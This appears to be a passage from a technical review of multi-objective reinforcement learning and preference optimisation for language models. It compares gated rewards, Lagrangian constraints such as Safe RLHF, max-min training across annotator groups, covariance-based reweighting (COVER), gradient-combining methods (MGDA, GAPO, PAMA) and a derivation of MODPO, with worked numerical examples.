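A softer gate can also help. *CONCUR* (2026) trains one model on mathematics, programming, instruction following and writing. If the main score p is below 0.5, an extra reward with score s contributes min(s, p). Otherwise it contributes s in full. For example, a program that scores 0.9 for length gets a length reward of 0.3 if it passes 30% of its tests and 0.9 if it passes 60%, so partial successes still receive some extra reward. For mathematics, where the main score is either 0 or 1, this works like an ordinary gate.

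Gates are particularly useful when an agent can collect small rewards over many steps. An agent that earns 0.1 points for each useful-looking action gets 2 points from 20 actions, twice the reward for solving a task worth 1 point. *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards* (2025) addresses this problem in software engineering by ignoring lower-level rewards until the higher-level reward passes a threshold. Final success is rare in these tasks, so the threshold has to be low enough for some attempts to pass.

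### Constraints with learned multipliers

A constraint sets a minimum for the average of a reward over many responses. The developer chooses one objective to maximise and a threshold θ_i for each of the others:

maximise J₀(π) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref), subject to J_i(π) ≥ θ_i

J_i is the average of reward i. The usual method gives each constraint a weight λ_i, called a Lagrange multiplier, and adjusts it during training. Lu and Jiang describe a version for GRPO:

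1. Measure the average of each constrained reward on the current batch.
2. Update each multiplier: λ_i ← max(0, λ_i + η(θ_i − average_i)), where η is a step size.
3. Compute an advantage for each objective and train on A₀ + Σ λ_i A_i.

If the threshold is 0.8, the average is 0.5 and η is 0.1, the multiplier rises by 0.03. It keeps rising until the average reaches 0.8, and falls if the average goes higher. These updates also correct for accidental differences in scale. If a reward model's scores and the threshold were three times as large, the multiplier would settle at a third of its previous value.

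*Safe RLHF* applied this approach to helpfulness and harmlessness. Annotators marked which of two responses was more harmful and whether each was safe. A cost model was trained on both labels, so that positive costs meant unsafe and negative costs meant safe. Annotators agreed with one another in 69% of helpfulness judgements and 67% of safety judgements, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

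The original aim of *Safe RLHF* was to keep the cost of every response at or below zero. This is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so the method limits the average cost instead, with an adjustable safety margin. Starting from Alpaca-7B, three rounds of training lowered the share of harmful responses from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human evaluators also rated the final model as much more helpful. These improvements can't be attributed to the constraint alone, because each round used new comparisons and later rounds added prompts from people trying to provoke harmful responses.

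A more direct test compared the first round of *Safe RLHF* with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and 5 or more favoured one objective at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave more balanced results, but GPT-4 still rated them below *Safe RLHF*.

### Why constraints select weights

If the achievable averages form a convex set, a constraint leads to a model that some weighted sum would also have selected. Suppose that at least one model satisfies every constraint with room to spare. A standard result in convex optimisation then guarantees multipliers λ_i ≥ 0 for which the best constrained model also maximises

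J₀(π) + Σ_i λ_i (J_i(π) − θ_i) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The thresholds are constants, so they don't affect which model is best. Dropping them leaves a weighted sum with weights of 1 and λ_i. Dividing the whole objective by 1 + Σλ_i makes the weights sum to 1 and divides β by the same amount.

In the earlier lock example, response A gives full instructions, B explains how locks work and C declines. Suppose the developer sets β to 1 and maximises helpfulness while requiring an average harmlessness of 1. The multiplier settles at about 1.2, and the optimal model gives A 18% of the time, B 45% and C 37%. A weighted sum with weights of 0.45 on helpfulness and 0.55 on harmlessness, and β at 0.45, would produce the same model.

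A constraint lets the developer specify a level of harmlessness without knowing which weights will achieve it. In theory, then, some fixed weight would have matched *Safe RLHF*, though perhaps one between the seven it tested. Actual training can still produce a different result, because changing the multiplier during training sends the model along a different path.

The example also shows the weakness of limiting only an average. The model gives full instructions almost one time in five, and the safe responses bring the average back within the limit. If every response had to have a harmlessness score of at least 0, the model would never give A, and would give B 80% of the time and C 20%. It would be almost as helpful on average (0.80 against 0.82) but would move further from the reference model. A weighted sum of the original rewards with a KL penalty cannot produce this result, because it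 always leaves A some probability.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) criticises the Lagrangian approach for ensuring safety only on average, and replaces the learned multiplier with a fixed penalty for violations. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes other successors to *Safe RLHF*, including HC-RLHF, which requires high confidence that the model meets its safety limit, and RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs rather than the average.

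### Choosing the thresholds

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) used constraints for a different purpose, to stop training from raising each reward beyond the point where it is a good guide to quality. They trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations, with one reward for similarity to the real reply and another for matching its intent, such as asking a question. As each reward rose, a separate measure of quality first improved and then declined. Because the rewards were correlated, the best stopping points for the two together differed from those for each alone.

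Moskovitz and colleagues' most successful method kept the model as close as possible to the reference model while holding both rewards at these points. It ended slightly ahead of a version that treated the points as minimums, and both did better than PPO with fixed weights. Each approach had ten initial runs to choose the weights or find the thresholds. The constrained method was also more stable when training lasted three times as long.

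Holding a reward at an exact level can require a negative multiplier, which pushes the reward down if it gets too high. The resulting model may be one that a weighted sum with non-negative weights would never select. The constraint is meant to avoid the highest scores when they no longer reflect quality.

The method was sensitive to the thresholds. Setting them 10% too low sped up early progress but lowered the final score, and setting them 10% too high also worsened the results. Moskovitz and colleagues reduced the work needed to find them by searching during a single, longer run. The search still had to use the quality measure repeatedly, which in practice might mean asking people to rate new responses. They also caution that the range of workable thresholds was small in their task, so the search may have started near a good answer.

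### Unstable multipliers

A multiplier reacts to the model's recent behaviour, and the model takes time to respond. If harmlessness is too low, the multiplier grows and may still be large after the model has met the target. Training then makes the model too cautious until the multiplier falls, and the cycle can repeat. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) calls *Safe RLHF* more complex and unstable than standard RLHF because it has to adjust the model and the multiplier at the same time.

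Moskovitz and colleagues point out that the usual convergence guarantees apply to the average of all the models produced during training, whereas developers want to use the final model. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) proposes a method with a guarantee for the final model.

Limiting the multipliers can help, but it matters how this is done. Moskovitz and colleagues used smooth functions to keep them between 0 and 1, or between −1 and 1 for exact targets. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports that in a reimplementation, the smooth function made the multipliers respond too slowly, so they stayed high long after the model had met the constraints. Clipping them at −1 and 1 instead avoided the delay.

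In GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation can cancel the multiplier, just as it can cancel a fixed weight. *Safety as a Budget* (2026) gives an example from models that handle images and text. On certain harmful prompts, the reward is proportional to 1 + λ, so changing λ doesn't affect the advantages. The paper's method therefore leaves out the division.

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) keeps the division by the standard deviation but normalises each objective separately before applying the multipliers, much as GDPO does with fixed weights. If the rewards are added first, they share one standard deviation, so changing one multiplier also changes the influence of the other objectives. Separate normalisation made the multipliers more stable. Each constraint's cost records whether a response breaks a rule, which makes thresholds easier to interpret because an average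 cost of 0.02 means that 2% of responses break the rule.

### Training for the worst-off group

The different rewards can also represent groups of people who disagree. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, maximise the average reward of whichever group is worst off:

max_π min_u J_u(π) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

J_u is the average reward according to group u. The method first sorts annotators into groups. It assigns each annotator to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on the choices of the annotators assigned to it, and repeats these two steps. At each iteration of reinforcement learning, it finds the group with the lowest J_u and runs a PPO update for that group.

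One argument for this approach is that a single reward model can predict a minority's preferences poorly. Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of annotators with different preferences. When the groups were the same size, one reward model predicted the first group's choices with 67% accuracy and the second's with 70%. When the first group was ten times larger, accuracy was 72% for that group and 42% for the minority, which is worse than chance.

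They then trained Tulu2-7B for three pairs of groups. The table gives win rates against the original model, with the majority's preferences first and the minority's second.

| Pair | MaxMin-RLHF | Single reward, equal groups | Single reward, ratio 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 57.5%, 60.0% | 56.0%, 52.0% | 55.1%, 45.1% |
| P2 | 54.5%, 56.0% | 53.7%, 54.0% | 54.0%, 46.0% |
| P3 | 57.8%, 55.6% | 55.9%, 52.6% | 56.0%, 45.0% |

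MaxMin-RLHF helped the minority without obviously hurting the majority. The clustering experiments used equal groups, so the fairer comparison is probably the middle column, where the gains are mostly small. The test used only 50 prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge.

Chakraborty and colleagues also prove that a model trained on one shared reward falls short of the best model for a given group, and that the shortfall grows as the group becomes smaller or more distinctive. They call this an impossibility result, but if the groups want different things, any single model will fall short for at least one of them. This includes a model trained with MaxMin-RLHF, which changes how the shortfall is distributed among the groups.

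It does so by choosing weights. *MPO* (2025) links the max-min objective to the weighted sum, as in the earlier discussion of the smallest average reward. A group that is worst off more often during training receives more updates, which gives it a larger weight.

Comparing groups also requires their rewards to have a common zero and scale, which pairwise comparisons don't provide. Adding a constant to all of one group's scores can make another group look worst off. Even when scores are comparable, training can focus mostly on a group that is hard to please. If that group's average can rise only from 0.2 to 0.25, while another group's could rise from 0.4 to 0.9, the second improvement doesn't increase the max-min objective.

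## Why one reward rises while another falls, and training that adjusts for it

Training can steadily raise a combined reward while one of the rewards in it falls. Lu and Jiang call this cross-objective interference and derive a rule for when it happens. Several methods try to prevent it by changing the weights, or the update itself, during training.

### The covariance law

Consider one small training step. The model moves to the distribution that maximises the combined score s minus 1/η times the KL divergence from the current model, where η is a small step size. As with the RLHF optimum, the solution multiplies each response's probability by exp(ηs) and rescales. For small η, this is approximately

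p_new(y|x) ≈ p(y|x) · [1 + η(s(x, y) − s̄(x))]

where s̄(x) is the average score for the prompt. Responses with above-average scores gain probability and the others lose it. Multiplying both sides by reward m and summing over the responses gives

change in average r_m ≈ η · Cov(r_m, s)

The covariance is taken over the model's own responses to each prompt and then averaged over prompts. It is positive if responses with high combined scores also tend to do well on objective m. For a weighted sum, it splits into

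Cov(r_m, s) = Σ_j w_j Cov(r_m, r_j)

This sum includes the objective's own variance, which always raises the objective, and its covariances with the other rewards, which can lower it.

Suppose 80% of a model's answers are correct and half are short. The short answers are correct 68% of the time and the long ones 92%. If each reward is 0 or 1, accuracy has a variance of 0.16, brevity has a variance of 0.25, and their covariance is −0.06. With a weight of w on accuracy and 1 − w on brevity, the changes are:

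- accuracy: η(0.16w − 0.06(1 − w)) = η(0.22w − 0.06)
- brevity: η(0.25(1 − w) − 0.06w) = η(0.25 − 0.31w)

Accuracy and brevity both improve when the accuracy weight is between about 0.27 and about 0.81. If the weight is lower, accuracy falls, and if it is higher, brevity falls. With equal weights, brevity improves almost twice as fast as accuracy.

These thresholds change as the model learns. Suppose that later 90% of the answers are correct, including 82% of the short ones and 98% of the long ones. The variance of accuracy is now 0.09 and the covariance is −0.04, so accuracy falls if its weight is below 0.31. A fixed weight of 0.3 would have raised accuracy earlier but now lowers it.

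The objectives can't all fall in the same small step, because the weighted sum of their changes is η times the variance of s, which is never negative. But as developers add objectives, a weaker negative correlation is enough to make one of them fall. With M equally weighted rewards of equal variance, an objective falls if its average correlation with the others is below −1/(M − 1). This can't happen with two objectives, because a correlation can't be below −1. The threshold is −0.5 for three objectives and about −0.07 for 15.

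PPO and GRPO don't take exactly this step, because they clip some of the updates. Lu and Jiang prove that an objective still improves if clipping removes a small enough part of the update.

### How common interference is

Lu and Jiang tested nine existing methods. Five combine rewards (equal fixed weights, Lagrangian multipliers, smooth Tchebycheff scalarisation, dynamic weights and PAMA), and four combine gradients (MGDA, GradNorm, Nash-MTL and FAMO). They counted an objective as suffering interference if it fell from its peak by more than both 15% of its range and a noise threshold while another objective improved.

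The main experiments used MATH-500 mathematics problems and three rewards, each 0 or 1, for accuracy, clarity and conciseness. The clarity reward required a marked final answer and visible steps. The conciseness reward required an answer shorter than the average of all training responses so far. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, accuracy suffered interference under every existing method except PAMA, which never learned the task. On the instruction-tuned version of that model, all nine methods met the definition, although PAMA barely changed the model. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, only equal fixed weights met it. Using GRPO instead of the simpler REINFORCE algorithm gave a similar pattern.

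Accuracy also fell on two larger models, from 67% to 51% on Qwen2.5-7B-Base and from 74% to 51% on Ministral-8B. On Qwen3-8B-Base, however, it rose from 31% to 80% on one set of problems and from 49% to 95% on another. The two models whose accuracy fell ended up writing answers of about 100 tokens, while Qwen3-8B-Base still wrote about 650. The conciseness reward encourages very short answers because its target tightens as the answers shrink. A reward for staying under a fixed limit would stop favoring shorter answers once the model met that limit, so these experiments may overstate how much interference a milder length reward would cause.

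Lu and Jiang also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base on each objective alone to check whether reinforcement learning itself was unstable. "Drop" is the fall in accuracy from its peak, in percentage points.

| Trained on | Final accuracy | Drop | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53.5% | 5.9 | 505 |
| Clarity | 13.4% | 34.9 | 1,020 |
| Conciseness | 0% | 15.3 | 2 |
| All three, equal weights | 35.9% | 14.1 | 113 |

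Accuracy fell a little even when it was the only objective, but most of the drop came from training on all three objectives together. Their gradients rarely pointed in opposing directions, so methods designed to resolve gradient conflicts had few to resolve.

### What the covariance misses

The covariance law correctly flagged one decline, in the helpfulness reward on IFEval, a test of following instructions. This reward, which counted words up to 150, had a negative covariance with the combined score on 42% of prompts. It fell by 0.04 during training, while the share of instructions followed rose by 0.19.

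The covariance barely predicted the drop in MATH-500 accuracy, which fell about 14 points from its peak even though hardly any training prompts had a negative covariance. On the summarisation set XSum, only 2% of prompts had a negative covariance, yet coverage of the reference summary fell from 0.24 to 0.05 as summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4. Lu and Jiang point out that the law describes a single small step, not the final result of training.

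Overfitting may also contribute to the declines. The covariances come from training prompts and the declines from test prompts, and the model trained on only 300 of MATH-500's 500 problems. The drop was smaller when training on accuracy alone, which suggests that overfitting isn't the whole explanation. The law also treats each prompt separately, whereas a network shares its parameters across prompts. If shortening answers doesn't reduce accuracy on easy problems, the model may learn to shorten all its answers. On a hard problem where every sampled answer is wrong, accuracy has no variance, so the covariance is zero and nothing counteracts the shortening.

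*MORA* (2026) attributes part of the trade-off between objectives to prompts that test only one of them. Answers to a request for a cake recipe can vary widely in helpfulness, but almost all are harmless. The two rewards hardly covary on such prompts, so the law shows no conflict, but the model also gets little practice at being helpful and harmless at once. To the extent that this is the cause, choosing better prompts would help more than adjusting the weights.

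None of this explains why Qwen3 models did better than Qwen2.5 models. Lu and Jiang's second theoretical result describes when training can stall at a poor solution. The risk is greater if the model gives the best response little probability, or if the gradients from different tokens cancel out. Some of the quantities in the result take too much computation for a real language model, so researchers can't yet use it to predict which models will show interference.

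### Raising weights when the covariance is low

Lu and Jiang's remedy, COVER (CTWA in an earlier version of the paper), monitors the covariances and raises the weight of any objective whose covariance is too low:

1. For each prompt, compute the covariance between each reward and the strength with which the update reinforces the responses.
2. Average this over the batch, and keep a moving average c_m for each objective.
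3. Measure the shortfall from a target c*_m: d_m = max(0, c*_m − c_m).
4. Multiply the objective's weight by exp(k · d_m), where k is a learning rate.

If every covariance is above its target, the weights stay fixed. A weight never falls, but its share of the total falls if other weights rise. The method needs no separate gradients and adds negligible overhead.

The table shows what happened on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base as Lu and Jiang raised the target for accuracy:

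| Target | Accuracy's final share of the weights | Final accuracy | Drop | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed weights) | 33% | 35.8% | 14.9 | 116 |
| 0.15 | 38% | 35.1% | 16.5 | 106 |
| 0.20 | 46% | 38.9% | 12.8 | 118 |
| 0.40 | 74% | 43.5% | 10.1 | 189 |

The covariance for accuracy was usually between 0.05 and 0.16 and never reached the two highest targets. The accuracy weight therefore rose at every step, and COVER acted much like a schedule that gradually shifts emphasis to accuracy. Some of the benefit may come simply from giving accuracy more weight. Lu and Jiang acknowledge that COVER sacrifices conciseness to protect accuracy rather than improving both.

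COVER works best when an objective declines slowly. On the programming dataset MBPP, the share of programs passing their tests fell by 9.0 points instead of 14.1, though the programs were less concise. On XSum, coverage lost almost half its value within ten steps, before COVER had changed the weights much, and the method ended no better than fixed weights.

A plain weighted sum sometimes does as well as COVER. On GSM8K, fixed weights caused no interference and gave 84.8% accuracy, against 83.0% with COVER. With GRPO on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, both methods reached about 62% on MATH-500.

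### Weights guided by hypervolume or gradients

*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposed two earlier methods, using the same three kinds of objective and mostly training Qwen3-8B.

The first method tests the model on a validation set after every step and measures how much hypervolume the new result adds to the best results so far. It then multiplies the combined reward in the next step by

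0.5 + 1.5 tanh(added hypervolume)

This factor is 0.5 if the last step added nothing and approaches 2 if it added a lot. Despite the description as dynamic weighting, all the rewards get the same factor, so the balance between them never changes. In standard GRPO, the division by the standard deviation cancels the factor altogether. The GRPO results are consistent with this. They are averages over the checkpoints on each run's Pareto front:

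| Weights (accuracy, conciseness, clarity) | Fixed | Hypervolume-guided |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 83.2%, 701 tokens | 85.0%, 619 tokens |
| Equal | 83.2%, 687 tokens | 82.5%, 683 tokens |
| 0.25, 0.375, 0.375 | 83.7%, 650 tokens | 84.0%, 731 tokens |

Neither version is consistently better. If the runs used GRPO's usual normalisation, differences of this size are probably noise.

The second method does change the balance. It computes the gradient g_i of each objective and updates the weights by

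w_i ← w_i · exp(η g_i · (g₁ + g₂ + ...) / μ)

before rescaling them to sum to 1. Here η is a learning rate, and μ controls how cautiously the weights move. The dot product is large if the objective has a large gradient and if improving it also helps the others. Lu and colleagues derive the rule by asking which weights would most improve the plain sum of all the objectives in the next step.

In one run, the weight on conciseness quickly fell to about 0.2 while the weight on accuracy kept growing, perhaps because the model soon learns to write short answers but takes longer to get more of them right. With GRPO, the gradient-based method reached 83.6% accuracy with 650 tokens. Three fixed weightings under the same training settings reached 83.0% to 83.6% with 831 to 861 tokens. With REINFORCE, the gradient-based method reached 80.2% accuracy, compared with 76.4% for the best fixed weighting.

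Computing separate gradients requires more computation, although Lu and colleagues did so only for the middle layers. An average run took 24 hours on eight Nvidia H200 processors, compared with 14 hours for the hypervolume method. The gradient-based method also had to omit the usual clipping and the token-level KL penalty in the rewards to remain mathematically valid. On Ministral-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, shorter answers were consistently less accurate, and both methods brought little benefit.

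### Combining gradients directly

At each step, the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) finds the shortest weighted average of the objectives' gradients. If its length is zero, the model is at a Pareto-stationary point. Otherwise, a small step in that direction improves all the objectives.

*Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* points out a drawback of MGDA, which improves all the objectives at the same rate when they all have some weight in the solution, even if one is nearly optimized and another is not. The paper's method, GAPO, divides each gradient by its length raised to a power p of 1 or 2, then finds the shortest weighted average. Objectives with longer gradients then improve faster.

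For example, suppose that the accuracy gradient has length 2, the brevity gradient has length 1, and they are perpendicular:

| Method | Update (accuracy direction, brevity direction) | Improvement in accuracy : brevity |
|---|---|---|
| Equally weighted sum | (1, 0.5) | 4 : 1 |
| MGDA | (0.4, 0.8) | 1 : 1 |
| GAPO, p = 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 2 : 1 |
| GAPO, p = 2 | (0.4, 0.2) | 4 : 1 |

When the gradients are perpendicular, GAPO with p = 2 moves in the same direction as the equally weighted sum, because its two adjustments cancel out. In Lu and Jiang's experiments, the gradients became close to perpendicular as training went on, so under those conditions GAPO with p = 2 would differ little from equal weights except in step size.

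A large gradient also doesn't always mean that an objective needs more work. A model that solves 1% of problems has a small accuracy gradient because few of its attempts succeed, while an easy length reward may have a large one. MGDA has the opposite weakness, since it gives more weight to small gradients whether the objective is nearly mastered or barely learned.

The GAPO experiments trained Mistral-7B with PPO for helpfulness and harmlessness. To save memory, they used only the gradients of the last layer to choose the weights. The table shows average scores on PKU-SafeRLHF from the reward models used in training:

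| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 2.33 | 1.78 |
| PPO on helpfulness | 9.52 | −11.77 |
| PPO on harmlessness | −7.21 | 13.05 |
| *Safe RLHF* | 5.02 | 1.83 |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 |
| GAPO, p = 1 | 7.48 | 7.92 |
| GAPO, p = 2 | 7.67 | 6.81 |

GAPO improved on MGDA for both objectives, and GPT-4o's ratings also favoured the version with p = 1. The comparison with *Safe RLHF* is less informative because the starting model already almost met the safety limit, so that method applied little pressure to make it safer.

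This table doesn't include an equally weighted sum, which matters because GAPO with p = 1 may be nearly the same method. Setting p = 1 rescales each gradient to length 1, so with two objectives, the shortest weighted average always gives each a weight of 0.5. The update rule in the paper's appendix applies these weights to the original losses instead of the rescaled gradients. If the code did the same, GAPO with p = 1 was PPO with equal weights.

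The paper compares weighted sums with P-GAPO, a version that applies the developer's weights to gradients of length 1. P-GAPO mostly did better than weighted sums at balanced weights of 0.4 and 0.6, and slightly worse at 0.2 and 0.8. Rescaling the gradients changes the effective weights, much as dividing rewards by their spread does, so the same nominal weights set a different balance in each method.

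### PAMA: avoiding the separate gradients

MGDA needs roughly n²d operations to compare the gradients of n objectives for a model with d parameters, or about 10¹² operations for ten objectives and ten billion parameters. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* introduces PAMA, which reduces this to about ten operations by working with the advantages instead of the gradients.

PAMA first sets all negative advantages to zero, so training reinforces good responses but never directly discourages bad ones. It then replaces the length of the combined gradient with an upper bound, which is the size of the combined advantage times a factor that doesn't depend on the weights. This bound is easy to minimise. If all the advantages are positive, the smallest one gets all the weight, and if any of them is zero, the bound's minimum is zero.

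This rule is strict when applied to individual responses, because the model learns only from those that are better than expected on every objective. A response with advantages of 2 for accuracy and 0.5 for brevity counts as 0.5, and one with advantages of 2 and −1 counts as zero.

PAMA's proof of convergence to a Pareto-stationary point applies to this modified loss, not to the original rewards. In the earlier medicine example, A scores (1, 0), B scores (0, 1) and C scores (0.4, 0.4). If the model gives each answer a third of the time, its average score is about 0.47 on both objectives. A and B are each below average on one objective, and C is below average on both, so the strict rule reinforces none of them. Yet replacing C with an even mixture of A and B would raise both averages to 0.5.

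PAMA did well in the PAMA paper's own tests, on models from 125 million to 7 billion parameters. When GPT-2 was trained to write long, positive film reviews, PAMA achieved higher scores on both rewards than a fixed weighted sum, while MGDA's approximate version had no advantage over the weighted sum. Length and positivity are easy to satisfy together.

PAMA did much worse on mathematics. Lu and colleagues reimplemented it because the code was not public, and got 36% accuracy, compared with about 83% for fixed weights. Its answers were over 1,900 tokens long, close to the 2,048-token limit. Lu and Jiang also found that PAMA failed to learn mathematics, and on IFEval its answers grew to the maximum length. This could be because too few responses are above average on every objective, or because the reimplementation differs from the original.

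### Reward statistics and staged objectives

Weights can also be based on the rewards' statistics, which adds almost no computation. *SAW* uses the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. For a reward of 0 or 1, this is 3 when the model succeeds 10% of the time, 1 at 50% and 0.33 at 90%. Weights proportional to it would shift training from mastered objectives to difficult ones. GDPO instead divides by the standard deviation, which boosts a reward equally at 10% and 90%.

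The coefficient of variation only makes sense if the reward has a meaningful zero. If a reward is 0 half the time and 1 half the time, the coefficient is 1. Adding 10 to every score lowers the coefficient to about 0.05. Scores from a Bradley-Terry reward model have an arbitrary zero, so a developer would have to choose a zero point before using such weights.

*STAGE* handles 15 criteria by adding objectives one after another instead of training on all of them from the start. The covariance law suggests why this could help. With 15 equal weights, an objective's own variance is only one of the 15 terms that determine whether it rises or falls, and slightly negative correlations with the others can outweigh it. The correlations would have to be much more negative to do this with only two or three objectives. The benefit may not last, though, because the later stages bring back all the covariances.

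### Comparison with well-tuned fixed weights

The gradient-based method of Lu and colleagues clearly beats fixed weights trained with the same settings, but fixed weights trained with better settings nearly match it. With fixed weights of 0.25, 0.375 and 0.375, GRPO produced 842-token answers under the settings chosen for the gradient-based method. Under the settings of the hypervolume experiments, the same weights gave 83.7% accuracy, 650 tokens and a clarity score of 0.97, compared with 83.6%, 650 tokens and 0.98 for the gradient-based method. The two setups differed in the learning-rate schedule and clipping, among other things, and these differences seem to have mattered about as much as the dynamic weights.

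The method's advantage also did not extend to Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base in Lu and Jiang's later tests, where final accuracy on MATH-500 was 36.1% with dynamic weights and 35.9% with equal fixed weights.

Lu and Jiang did a more careful comparison for COVER on IFEval. They tried four fixed weightings, including COVER's own average weights:

| Weights (helpfulness, instructions, conciseness) | Helpfulness | Instructions followed |
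|---|---|---|
| 0.33, 0.34, 0.33 | 0.715 | 0.693 |
| 0.34, 0.35, 0.31 (COVER's average) | 0.764 | 0.676 |
| 0.45, 0.30, 0.25 | 0.954 | 0.626 |
| 0.55, 0.25, 0.20 | 0.993 | 0.612 |
| COVER | 0.729 | 0.714 |

The table leaves out conciseness because each run measured it against the average length of its own responses. The model trained with COVER followed more instructions than one trained with weights fixed at COVER's averages. Lu and Jiang take this as a sign that the timing of the weight changes matters. But the COVER model also scored lower on helpfulness, so it may just have reached a different trade-off. It beat the model trained with equal weights on both objectives, but by less than the variation between runs.

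As with constraints, some fixed weighting would in theory match any adaptive method on average rewards. An adaptive method can still help by taking a better path through training, or by finding good weights in one run instead of several. The second benefit depends on how much tuning the method itself needs. COVER's best accuracy target was 0.40 on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. On Qwen2.5-7B-Base, the same target gave an average accuracy of 16% after 210 steps, compared with 31% for fixed weights and 46% for a target of 0.10. A developer using COVER may therefore have to search for a target instead of a set of weights.

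## Contrastive losses on preference pairs with several objectives

Developers who use DPO with several objectives can combine them in the labels, in the loss or in the gradients. The same weights can produce different models depending on this choice.

### Combining labels or losses

Developers can combine the objectives before training starts. They score both answers in each pair with every reward model, take a weighted sum of each answer's scores, and label the answer with the higher total as preferred. They then run ordinary DPO on these labels.

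If people have compared the answers separately for each objective, developers don't need reward models. They can minimise a weighted average of the DPO losses, as in the baseline that Zhou and colleagues call DPO loss weighting:

L = w₁ L_DPO(D₁) + w₂ L_DPO(D₂)

D₁ contains the comparisons for objective 1 and D₂ those for objective 2. The formula resembles a weighted sum of rewards, but it has a different optimum.

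### Why weighting losses differs from weighting rewards

Suppose that answer A leads answer B by 4 points on helpfulness but trails it by 1 point on harmlessness. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people choose A as the more helpful answer 98% of the time and as the more harmless one 27% of the time. Let h be the reward gap that the trained model implies:

h = β log(π(A|x) / π_ref(A|x)) − β log(π(B|x) / π_ref(B|x))

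With many labels for each objective, the weighted loss on this pair is

−p log σ(h) − (1 − p) log σ(−h), where p = w₁σ(4) + w₂σ(−1)

The loss is lowest when σ(h) = p. With equal weights, p is the average of 0.98 and 0.27, or about 0.63, so h is 0.51. Averaging the rewards instead gives a gap of 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. With β at 1, averaging the losses would multiply the reference model's odds of A over B by 1.7, while averaging the rewards would multiply them by 4.5.

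This calculation assumes that both objectives have labels for the same pair and that the model can fit any gap. If the labels are on different pairs, the trade-off depends on how the network generalises from one set of pairs to the other.

The two methods can favour different answers. With a weight of 0.25 on helpfulness, the weighted reward gap is 0.25 in favour of A, but weighting the losses gives a gap of 0.21 in favour of B. They differ because probabilities level off as the reward gap grows. If A led by 8 points on helpfulness instead of 4, the equally weighted reward gap would rise from 1.5 to 3.5, but h would rise only from 0.51 to 0.55. Weighted losses therefore limit how far a very high score on one objective can compensate for a low score on another.

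With more than two answers, the targets may also be inconsistent. If the score gaps between B and a third answer, C, are the same as those between A and B, then A leads C by 8 points on helpfulness and trails it by 2 on harmlessness. Averaging the probabilities gives a target gap of 0.24 between A and C, but the target gaps between A and B and between B and C add up to 1.03. No model can match all three, so the result depends on how often each pair appears in the data. Weighted rewards don't have this problem, because the gap between A and C always equals the sum of the other two.

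Real datasets often have only one label per objective for each pair. The table shows what each method would fit on the original pair alone if A were labeled more helpful and B more harmless.

| Method, with equal weights | Fitted gap |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum of rewards | 1.5 |
| Weighted losses, many labels per objective | 0.51 |
| Weighted losses, one label per objective | 0 |
| DPO on one label from the combined reward | Grows without limit |

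The last row shows that a label doesn't record the strength of a preference. The combined reward favours A by 1.5 points, but the label would be the same if it favoured A by 0.01. The DPO loss keeps falling as h grows, so only other pairs or the end of training limit h. A developer could avoid this by drawing the label at random, with probability σ(1.5), or 82%, of choosing A. Over many draws, the best fit is then h = 1.5.

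### Deriving MODPO

Zhou and colleagues' own method, multi-objective direct preference optimisation (MODPO), aims for the same optimum as MORLHF. It requires comparisons for one objective, k, and reward models for all the others. The derivation has four steps:

1. Start from the optimum for the weighted sum and solve for the reward: Σ_i w_i r_i(x, y) = β log(π_w(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).
2. Move the other rewards to the right-hand side and divide by w_k. This expresses r_k through the model's probabilities and the other rewards.
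3. Substitute this into the Bradley-Terry formula for objective k. As in DPO, Z(x) cancels.
4. Replace π_w with the model in training and the other true rewards with reward model scores. Then maximise the probability of the recorded choices.

The resulting loss is

L_MODPO = −E[ log σ( (β/w_k) log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − (β/w_k) log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)) − m ) ]

m = (1/w_k) Σ_{i≠k} w_i (r_i(x, y_w) − r_i(x, y_l))

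Here y_w and y_l are the preferred and rejected answers for objective k, and m is the margin. Compared with DPO, the loss uses β/w_k in place of β and subtracts the margin. In the example with A and B, training on helpfulness labels with equal weights gives σ(2h + 1) as the probability that A wins. This matches the true probability, σ(4), when h is 1.5, the same value as with weighted rewards.

Because MODPO has the same optimum as MORLHF, it also lets a high score on one objective compensate for a low score on another. Zhou and colleagues list the assumption that human preferences combine linearly as a limitation. The equivalence depends on accurate reward models, enough data and a sufficiently flexible network. Each weight vector still needs its own training run, although the runs can share the reward models. Lee and colleagues point out that MODPO avoids the reinforcement learning step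 but still requires reward modelling.

The method adds only two lines of code to DPO. In their safety experiments, Zhou and colleagues first trained a model on harmlessness comparisons with DPO, then used β log(π/π_ref) from that model as the harmlessness reward. They then trained the final models on helpfulness comparisons. The harmlessness model is also the final model when all the weight is on harmlessness. Swapping the roles of the two datasets or using a separate reward model made little difference.

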